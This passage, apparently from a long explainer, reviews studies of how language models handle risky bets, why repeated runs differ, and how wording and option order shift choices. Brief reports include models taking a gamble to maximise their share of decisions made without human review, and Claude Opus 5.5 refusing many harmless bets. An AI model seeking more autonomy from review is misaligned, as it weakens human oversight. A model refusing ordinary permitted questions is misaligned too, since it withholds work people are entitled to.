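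Nobandegani and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a principle: when choosing between two options, remove any event they have in common. With this instruction, it removed black from the second choice and bet on red both times, though it still gave faulty explanations in some runs. The principle nearly states the solution, so the result shows that GPT-4 could apply a rule it was given, not that it became more rational in general. The puzzles are also well known, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

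GPT-4's results on the two puzzles fit the idea that stated odds help. It passed when it was given every probability and could multiply them, and failed when one was missing. But this was only one model answering a handful of questions, and the puzzles also differ in other ways.

### Picking the likelier side and deciding how much to stake

Knowing all the odds of a bet doesn't always settle the whole decision. The Cambridge Gambling Task, a psychological test, separates choosing what to bet on from choosing how much to bet. The experimenter hides a coin in one of ten boxes, some red and the rest blue. The player sees how many boxes are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and decides what share of their points to bet on the guess.

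Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the task to five models and 120 people. All five models picked the more common colour nearly every time, whether the split was six to four or nine to one. People did so less reliably, especially when the split was close.

The models differed from people in how much they bet. At odds of six to four, people bet about a quarter of their points, and they bet considerably more as the odds improved. GPT-4o generally bet less than half of its points and changed its bet little. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds.

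Betting 90% regardless of the odds sounds reckless, but it is close to what maximising expected value requires. Suppose a correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it. If the likelier colour has probability p and the player bets a fraction f of their points, the expected gain, as a share of those points, is:

f × (2p − 1)

The expected gain is 0.2f at six to four and 0.8f at nine to one. Both are positive, so a player who cares only about expected value should bet as much as possible each time. Accordingly, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores in the gambling study. A player who wants to limit the risk of losing most of their points should bet less at six to four than at nine to one, as people did. GPT-4o's moderate, nearly constant bets are hard to reconcile with either aim, and its total score was about the same as people's.

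The odds determine which colour to pick, but the size of the bet depends on what the player wants. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on a wider set of questions. They asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families ten questions about beliefs (judgements about what is likely) and six about preferences.

One of the preference questions comes in two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, you choose between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having equal chances of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second. Either answer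 is reasonable by itself, but expected utility theory rules out the combination.

More advanced models answered the belief questions better. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On the preference questions, more advanced models shared more human inconsistencies. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

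Bini and colleagues found the same split in two tasks closer to finance. When forecasting the next values in a series, larger models judged more accurately how long a rise or fall would last. But when deciding how much to invest in a stock, they were more influenced by the parts of its price chart that stood out, as people are.

Bini and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question. All the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend in preferences seems to have changed since.

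### One bet in many wordings

The best evidence on recent models comes from Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Their basic bet, described earlier, is a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. They ran many versions of it to see whether the certainty equivalent changed.

Some versions changed how the model received the question or gave its answer. Others reworded or reformatted the prompt without changing its content. For instance, "50% chance" became "5 in 10 times", the options appeared in a table or a block of code, or the instructions had the tone of a legal document, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. The rest added one sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer."

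The table gives results for four recent models, measured in tokens. The first row shows the spread between repeated runs of the same prompt, and the other rows show the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across versions. Higher numbers mean less stability, and Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four on every measure.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
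|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The "Rewording" and "Added sentence" rows cover only the 80% of versions whose results varied least, so a zero there doesn't mean that no wording had any effect. Some of the added sentences may also be relevant to the choice. One tells the model that the tokens have no use, and another that they convert to computing credits. A chooser with a genuine preference might reasonably respond to either, so part of Opus 5's shift in that row may not be a fault, though the effect of option order is harder to justify.

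The researchers compared fifteen OpenAI models from the GPT-4 to the GPT-5.6 generation, in three sizes. Newer and larger models were generally more stable, with a few exceptions among the smaller ones. Over the generations, the models also moved towards risk neutrality, though less steadily at the smaller sizes. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The average for the smallest models fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

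A value near 9.5 counts as neutral because the sure amounts rise one token at a time, so the answers don't show where between 9 and 10 a model would switch. A slightly risk-averse model that valued the gamble at 9.3 tokens would have given the same answers as a risk-neutral one.

This trend conflicts with the one Bini and colleagues found, in which more advanced models had more human-like preferences. The two studies cover different generations of models and different questions. The token bet involves only gains and even odds, so it can't show whether a model's preferences switch between gains and losses, as people's do.

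### Are newer models steadier because they calculate?

Models became more stable and more risk neutral over the same period. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes happened because newer models increasingly choose by calculating the expected value. For the token bet, the expected value is always 10, whether the prompt reads like a contract or a detective novel, so a model that follows the calculation will be both stable and risk neutral. If this hypothesis is right, the stability comes from the calculation and is weak evidence that the model has a settled attitude to risk.

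Two results from the older models support this idea. The models were closer to risk neutral when one prompt listed all the sure amounts than when each amount had its own prompt. They were also closer when they wrote out their reasoning than when they gave only an answer. Both the combined list and the written reasoning make it easier to calculate the bet's expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

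The first comparison has another possible explanation. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15, so the middle of the list is 10, which is also the expected value. A model that sees the whole list and switches halfway down will look risk neutral without calculating anything. The comparison between written reasoning and bare answers doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

The researchers also examined what models wrote when making their choices. They took an older and a newer model from each of seven families and gave them more realistic decisions, such as which crop a drought-stricken region should plant. Two other models classified the replies, including all 13,538 in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value.

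Most of the older models could do the arithmetic. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies in which they chose against it. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of these choices, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. More often, the older models worked out the expected value and then chose against it because of the story.

Newer models engaged with the scenario less often. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The hypothesis therefore needs a small correction: newer models became steadier by acting on the calculation more consistently, not by learning to calculate. GPT is a partial exception, because the share of its replies that stated the gamble's expected value also rose, from 54% to 94%.

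This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice. They also didn't intervene on the calculation itself, for example by training a model to stop using expected value and checking whether its answers became less stable.

### When the numbers don't settle the goal

If models were stable only because they calculate expected value, they should be less stable whenever their choices depart from it. Mikaelson and colleagues found this prediction only partly true and revised their explanation.

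Models were about equally risk-averse in two kinds of scenario. In one, the low payoff is a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and nothing in the prompt explains how much that matters. In the other, the low payoff crosses a threshold with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized.

The researchers measured how far rewording moved the certainty equivalent, as a fraction of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs. It moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios without a stated consequence, and by 0.01 to 0.06 in three matched threshold scenarios. On the 20-token bet, these shifts would equal about 3 to 5 tokens in the first group and 0.2 to 1.2 tokens in the second.

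The researchers' revised explanation is that a model is stable when the situation lets it commit to a single rule, such as "choose the higher expected value" or "never risk closing the bridge". When the prompt leaves the goal open, the model has to decide in each run whether to maximise the quantity or be careful with it, and small changes in wording can change the decision. In some scenarios, such as the one about crops, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and it rests mainly on six scenarios.

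One scenario about an AI system's autonomy shows how the goal can matter more than the numbers. The model can either accept a fixed share of decisions that it may make without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10 decisions in every 100, an average of 45. In one run, Claude Opus 5 chose a sure 14 over the gamble and explained that it didn't regard autonomy as something to maximise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each took the gamble over a sure 34, because 45 is more than 34. All three replies were consistent with the stated numbers, but the models differed over whether a higher number was better.

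The numbers may not even settle what to calculate. In another scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions chooses between a fund with a certain return and one with equal chances of earning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The average annual return of the second fund is 7%. But returns compound, and the average amount of money after ten years is:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16 times the original sum

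A steady return of about 8% would produce the same amount. Some of GPT-5.6's replies used this calculation instead of the simple average. A certain 7.5% is better than the gamble by the simple average but worse by this calculation. This scenario also made otherwise risk-neutral models cautious most often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both turned down gambles with a higher average return, reasoning that a bad decade would hurt retired teachers more than a good one would help them.

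### Larger sums and other people's tokens

Models don't always make risk-neutral choices, even on a bare bet. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and the other three frontier models grew more cautious as the sums increased. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the gamble at about 5% below its expected value when that value was $10, and 15% below when it was $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10% to 24%, so it valued equal chances of $5 million and $15 million at about $7.6 million.

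The prompt in this experiment stated the expected value of every gamble, so poor arithmetic can't explain why the models chose more cautiously than those values would suggest. They may have been reproducing the caution that people show with large sums, or their training may have made them careful when the stakes are high. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout. But in another set of plain dollar gambles, Llama valued a 50% chance of $8 at about $3.40, 15% below the expected value, and a 50% chance of $400 at about $123, 38% below. Perhaps the stated expected value kept Llama risk-neutral in the first experiment. That would fit the idea that stated numbers make a choice easier, but the researchers didn't test it.

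Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the tokens. The researchers asked nine models to make the 20-token choice for themselves, for a person or for another AI system, and to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of them responded to the change:

| | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
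| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing on behalf of a person. Most people are risk-averse and a good agent would take this into account, so the extra caution isn't inconsistent. The four models that ignored the recipient, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were easier to predict but may have served a cautious person less well.

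Attaching a consequence to the tokens usually made models more cautious too. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by about one token when the tokens determined how strongly the researchers would steer its future behaviour towards helpfulness. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences, so its choices in the token game looked like those of a pure expected-value maximiser, unlike its choices about millions of dollars and teachers' pensions.

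Not all newer models follow the trend towards stable calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused the autonomy question in 89% of runs when the gamble came first and in 1% when the sure option came first. It also refused some bets without a story, in up to a third of runs.

### Why a bet can be easier than an errand

These results suggest an explanation for the contrast between bets and the car wash question. The token bet prompt contains everything the model needs: two options, their payoffs and the probabilities. Many textbooks explain the standard method for combining them. The car wash question leaves out the deciding fact, so the model has to supply it before any method can help. The only number in the question, the distance, suggests the wrong answer.

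Experiments support parts of this explanation. Written reasoning brought older models closer to the expected value on the token bet. In the CORE-100 scenarios, stating the hidden constraint made Llama 4 Scout much more accurate. But researchers haven't presented the same decision to one model both as a bet with every number stated and as an everyday question with a premise missing, then compared its answers. The claim that the missing premise explains the whole difference is therefore still a conjecture.

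There are at least two other explanations. Models may find simple gambles easy because such gambles are common in economics textbooks and psychology papers. Researchers also judge the two kinds of question by different standards. Walking to the car wash is a mistake, but a model can "solve" the token bet with almost any set of consistent choices.

The habit that makes newer models stable on bets might hurt them on everyday questions. GPT-5.6 usually ignored the story and went straight to the numbers, which works when the story is irrelevant. But in the car wash question, only the story shows that the car has to be there. SaliTrap's results also suggest this problem, since models fell for its impossible requests more often when the requests contained more numbers. No study has tested whether the models that are most stable on bets are also the most likely to get the car wash question wrong.

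## Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Given the same prompt ten times, GPT-5 recommended driving to the car wash seven times and walking three times. Researchers need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same before they can tell whether a new wording or a different bet has changed its choice.

### Random draws that redirect the reasoning

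Much of the variation is deliberate and comes from the random draw of each word. When a model writes out its reasoning, an early draw can affect the answer more than the last one, because each new word depends on all the words before it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended driving, the correct answer, in four of ten runs of the car wash question. In one correct run, it started from the aim of washing the car and worked out that the car had to be there, whereas in a wrong run it started from how short the distance was.

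Runs can diverge at more points on longer tasks. The newsletter article *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* describes an experiment in which six models analysed the same data ten times under each of several settings. Runs with identical settings sometimes reached different conclusions about the same research question. The models had made different choices about which files to exclude, how to break ties and what to do about missing data. Human analysts also disagree about such choices, so a different conclusion isn't always an error.

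### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, identical prompts should produce identical answers. In practice they often don't, because computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

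A model's scores come from very long sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the service is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's scores can therefore shift slightly when other people send more or fewer requests. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the same explanation.

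Tiny shifts in a model's calculations can change its answer when two possible next words are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 words. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

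The fix slows the model down. A test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of the new software.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much rounding affects accuracy. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For the two models that didn't reason at length, it was less than 2 points. With more precise arithmetic, the variation on these problems almost disappeared.

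In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the second run continued with "have". Reasoning models had many such near-ties, and their answers were long, so an early difference had more time to grow. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), their answers diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 words.

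The two accounts differ on one detail. Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition also depends on which of a processor's parallel operations run first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Its researchers repeated the same multiplication on the same data and got the same result every time, even though the processor was working in parallel. Both groups agree that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers.

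### Updates and memory

A company can update a model without changing the product's name, so answers collected months apart may come from different models. That might be why GPT-5.5 gave different answers in two Opper polls, but with only one answer from each poll, we can't tell whether the model had changed or the difference came from random sampling.

Some chat apps also save information from a user's earlier conversations and add it to later prompts. Two people who type the same question into their own accounts may therefore send the model different prompts, which don't count as runs of the same prompt under the definition used here. Researchers usually avoid this problem by sending prompts directly to the model through a programming interface, with no earlier conversation.

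### The car wash test on 53 models

The best-known example of run-to-run variation is the car wash test that Wunderlich ran for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for adding context to prompts. His article ends by promoting those tools, so Opper had a commercial interest in the result. Li and colleagues cite the test in their work on the question.

Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, which had to choose one option and give a reason. He left each model's settings at their defaults and used no memory or additional instructions. On a single run, 11 models recommended driving. He then ran the same prompt ten more times on every model.

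| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | How many were right in the earlier single run | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 0 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 | 1 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar |

Only five of the 11 models that passed the single run were right in all ten repeated runs. The average hardly changed, from 21% of single runs (11 of 53) to 20% of repeated runs (106 of 530), although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with repetition. Fewer models passed because being right ten times in a row is harder than being right once.

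The most surprising change was in Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, which was right on the single run and then wrong ten times. If its chance of answering correctly was the same on every run, this sequence had at most a 3.5% chance of occurring. That is unlikely for any one model, but less surprising when 53 models were tested. The model or its search results might also have changed between the two tests.

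These choice rates apply only to this prompt and set-up. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving in one run out of ten here, but when Li and colleagues made it answer immediately, it favoured driving with every wording they tried.

Opper had the data company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich says 48 of the 53 models did worse, but in his own results the number is 46, because seven models scored 80% or more.

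He also compares GPT-5's seven out of ten with the human figure of 71.5%. The numbers are close, but they measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got the question right, while GPT-5's 70% is the share of its runs that were right. Someone who realises that the car has to be at the car wash would probably give the same answer if asked again, but GPT-5 could answer correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

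### How much ten runs can show

A model with a choice rate of 0.7 for the right answer passes a single run 70% of the time. Its chance of passing ten in a row is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

That is about 3%. The demanding test rules out most models that are only fairly reliable, but not all. A model that is right 80% of the time still has about an 11% chance of passing all ten runs.

An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of choice rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. After ten successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate at which such a run of successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

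p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.69

The five models with perfect scores could have true rates as low as 0.69. GPT-5's seven successes in ten are compatible with rates from about 0.35 to 0.93, so we can't tell whether it is usually right. The data also don't distinguish it from the two models that scored eight.

The results of the 33 models that failed all ten runs are likewise compatible with success rates of up to 0.31. Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to these models, but ten runs can't show that. A model that is right 10% of the time would fail all ten runs about a third of the time.

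For results away from the extremes, the standard error gives a quick estimate of the uncertainty. With a choice rate of p and n independent runs, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a choice rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 14 percentage points for ten runs, 5 for a hundred and 1.4 for a thousand. Halving it takes four times as many runs. When every run gives the same answer, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero, so the exact interval is needed instead.

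### Why more runs can't replace more questions

Repeating a question reduces uncertainty about how often a model answers it correctly, but not about how well that question represents others. For example, a thousand runs of the car wash question would measure GPT-5's accuracy on it very precisely, without showing how often the model would get a similar question right, such as one where a bicycle has to be at the repair shop.

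Suppose a test has N questions, chosen at random from a larger set, and each is run R times. The variance of the model's average score, which is the standard error squared, is:

B/N + W/(N × R)

Here B is how much the model's true success rate varies from question to question, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Adding runs shrinks only the term containing W. With a single question, all of B remains no matter how many runs there are.

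In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how large the first term can be. They gave 16 models 100 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. Tests checked whether each program worked. The table shows results for six of the models with the longer prompt.

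| | Average success rate | Problems solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% |

If GPT-4.1 had the same 59.6% chance of solving every problem, it would have solved about 7.5% of them five times in a row. It actually did so for 47.5%, so its success depended much more on the problem than on the run.

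Repeating the same problems removes only part of the uncertainty in a model's score. With one run of each of 100 problems, the standard error of GPT-4.1's score is about 4.9 percentage points. The variation that Zhou and colleagues report implies that even unlimited runs of the same problems would reduce it only to about 4.4. Running 400 different problems once each would reduce it to about 2.5.

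### Steady averages and changing answers

Repeated runs are still worth doing, because an average doesn't show which questions a model gets right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same success rate on the programming problems, but Sonnet solved 43% of them every time, while Gemini solved 36% every time. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher average than GPT-4.1-mini but solved fewer problems in all five runs.

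Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap between the two measures in the study, at 17.8 percentage points. Each problem that the model solved in some runs but not others can add at most 0.8 percentage points to this gap, so at least 23 of the 100 problems must have had mixed results.

A model's total score can stay nearly constant while its results on individual items change from run to run. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times. The model's overall scores stayed within about a point of each other. On average, its work passed an audit on 49.6% of items. It passed 24% of the items every time, failed 28% every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When the researchers gave the model the specification it had to meet, only 4% to 6% of items had mixed results.

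The measure that matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who can test a program and try again needs only one success. A model with a 70% success rate will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 17% of the time. The second figure is closer to what matters to someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

Two runs can also agree in one respect and differ in another. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Claude was the most consistent of four models in how many steps it took to fix a piece of software, but the fixes it submitted had an average similarity of only 0.13 between runs. Gemini was much less consistent in steps, yet its fixes were more alike, at 0.42, partly because it got stuck repeating the same commands.

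A model's general approach can vary less between runs than the details of its answers. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested models on writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 of 72 problems in all three runs and used the same general approach each time for 38 of them.

### Have newer models become more repeatable?

Newer models gave steadier answers to the token bet, but that bet requires only one choice. Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistant tasks. Each model attempted each task five times.

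The models became much more accurate over this period, but the consistency of their outcomes stayed low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One proposed explanation is that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in different orders.

The consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task, falls sharply with occasional failures. A model that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. With five runs, chance also affects the score. A model that succeeds exactly half the time should score zero, but it will average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided.

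Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that random draws wouldn't cause the variation. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, whose developers don't let users change the setting, so the results for those models don't show how much of the inconsistency came from random draws and how much from rounding or other causes.

### Answers that are repeatable and wrong

The 33 models that never recommended driving gave the same answer on every run, so checking for agreement across runs would have made that answer look more trustworthy. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but it still recommended walking.

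A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Sonar Pro recommended driving in four runs because it calculated that walking would cause more pollution, counting the energy needed to produce the walker's food. Sonar made much the same argument in every run, but it concluded that driving was better in the single run and that walking was better in the ten repeated runs.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) found repeatable errors on a scientific task. She gave three models a table of statistics on how active genes were under different conditions, and asked them to select genes by rules such as a cut-off for statistical significance. A standard statistical program provided the correct list. She measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common.

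In one task, the three models had to pick the top 20 genes among borderline cases. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs, but only one model's list was right.

| | Agreement between its own runs | Agreement with the correct list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Because invented names recurred from run to run, repeating the prompt wouldn't have exposed them, but checking the names against the table would have.

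The study used a single dataset, so it doesn't show how common such errors are or which model is generally best. Claude also scored zero on the simplest task, selecting genes below a stated cut-off, while the other two models did it perfectly. A failure that complete might come from how Claude read the table rather than how it reasoned about statistics.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

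Statisticians call an error that stays the same across runs bias and one that changes between runs variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme at Anthropic, used this distinction to study how models fail:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The car wash test gives a simple example. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of runs in which a model is right. The average squared error is 1 − p, and it splits into:

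1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

If GPT-5's true rate of correct answers is 0.7, its error is 0.30, of which 0.09 comes from bias and 0.21 from variance. A model that is right one time in ten has an error of 0.90, of which 0.81 comes from bias. For a model that is never right, all the error comes from bias.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It concerns repeated answers to the same question, so it is unrelated to coherence in the sense used here. In the car wash example, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. GPT-5 therefore scores 70%, and a model that is never right scores 0%. A high score means that a model's errors are inconsistent, not that it performs badly.

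The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly calculated the split from the probabilities of the options, but the squared-error version gave similar results.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Errors were much less consistent among the longer answers, although both groups were about equally accurate. This fits the idea that small differences accumulate as a model writes, but the researchers didn't test the cause.

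Larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on the hard questions too, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. For o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Majority voting has a similar effect. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will be right about 92% of the time, but if it is right only 10% of the time, the majority will almost never be right.

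Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may be more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This conclusion goes well beyond their results, which come from 2025 models and mostly from tasks with clear correct answers. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a poorly chosen goal. On the multiple-choice questions, they changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so part of the variance on those questions reflects sensitivity to the prompt rather than different answers to an identical prompt.

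The split also requires a correct answer to measure bias against. For some open-ended questions about AI safety, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. The choice between a sure 9 tokens and the gamble has no correct answer either, so there too only the variation can be measured.

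## Why a change of wording changes the choice

A model computes its scores from the whole prompt, so any change to the text can change them, even one that most people would ignore. A small shift in the scores can reverse the choice when the options are nearly tied, but it makes little difference when the model strongly favours one option.

Someone with a settled preference would choose the same option regardless of how the options were ordered or labeled. They might change their mind if the new wording added relevant information.

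### Option order

Some models choose mostly by the position of the options, and averaging over both orders can hide this. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They gave each model 960 prompts, varying the later sum, the deadline, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation. When the prompt sets no deadline, either answer is reasonable. Waiting for $100,000, the smallest later sum, returns about 18.5% a year.

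The table shows how often five of the models chose the later reward when there was no deadline.

| Model | Later reward listed first | Later reward listed second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Sonnet 4.6 usually chose whichever reward was listed second, so its overall rate of 55% makes it seem nearly indifferent between the two. Opus 4.7 chose the later reward almost every time, regardless of the order in which they were listed.

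Log-odds make it possible to separate preference from position. Suppose a model picks an option in 80% of runs when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, an average of 55%. Assume that the log-odds consist of a preference term, v, and a position term, b, which helps the option when it comes first and hurts it equally when it comes second:

v + b = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39

v − b = ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85

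Half the sum of these equations gives v ≈ 0.27, and half the difference gives b ≈ 1.12. Without the position term, the model would pick the option about 57% of the time. The model slightly prefers the option, but position influences its choice about four times as much.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives a preference term of about 0.6 for the later reward and a position term of about 2.2 for the second option. Without the position effect, it would choose the later reward a little over 60% of the time. This estimate is rough, because each percentage combines single answers to 48 different prompts. The method doesn't work for Haiku 4.5, because a rate of 100% has infinite log-odds.

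Buchanan and Foster used the same correction in their portfolio experiment. They presented each pair of portfolios twice, swapping the options the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds of A over B. The position effect cancels out if it is the same size both times.

A position effect of a given size matters most when the options are nearly tied. If v were 4 in the example above, with the same b of 1.12, the choice rate would be 95% in one order and 99% in the other. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models fit this pattern on prompts with a deadline. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month reward can arrive in time, and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in both orders for 94% to 100% of pairs. With a deadline of 50 years, both rewards can arrive in time, and it gave the same answer for only 73%. The Claude models were also most sensitive to order at 20 and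 50 years. But most model families were instead most sensitive to order at one to five years, when only one reward could arrive in time, as in the earlier example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

The Claude models almost always chose the sooner reward when the deadline was under ten years and the later reward when it was ten. The later reward arrives in exactly ten years, so a model would switch at that point whether it followed a ten-year cutoff or reasoned about when each reward could arrive. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether Rios-Sialer and colleagues are right that the models followed a simple cutoff rule and weren't reasoning about arrival times.

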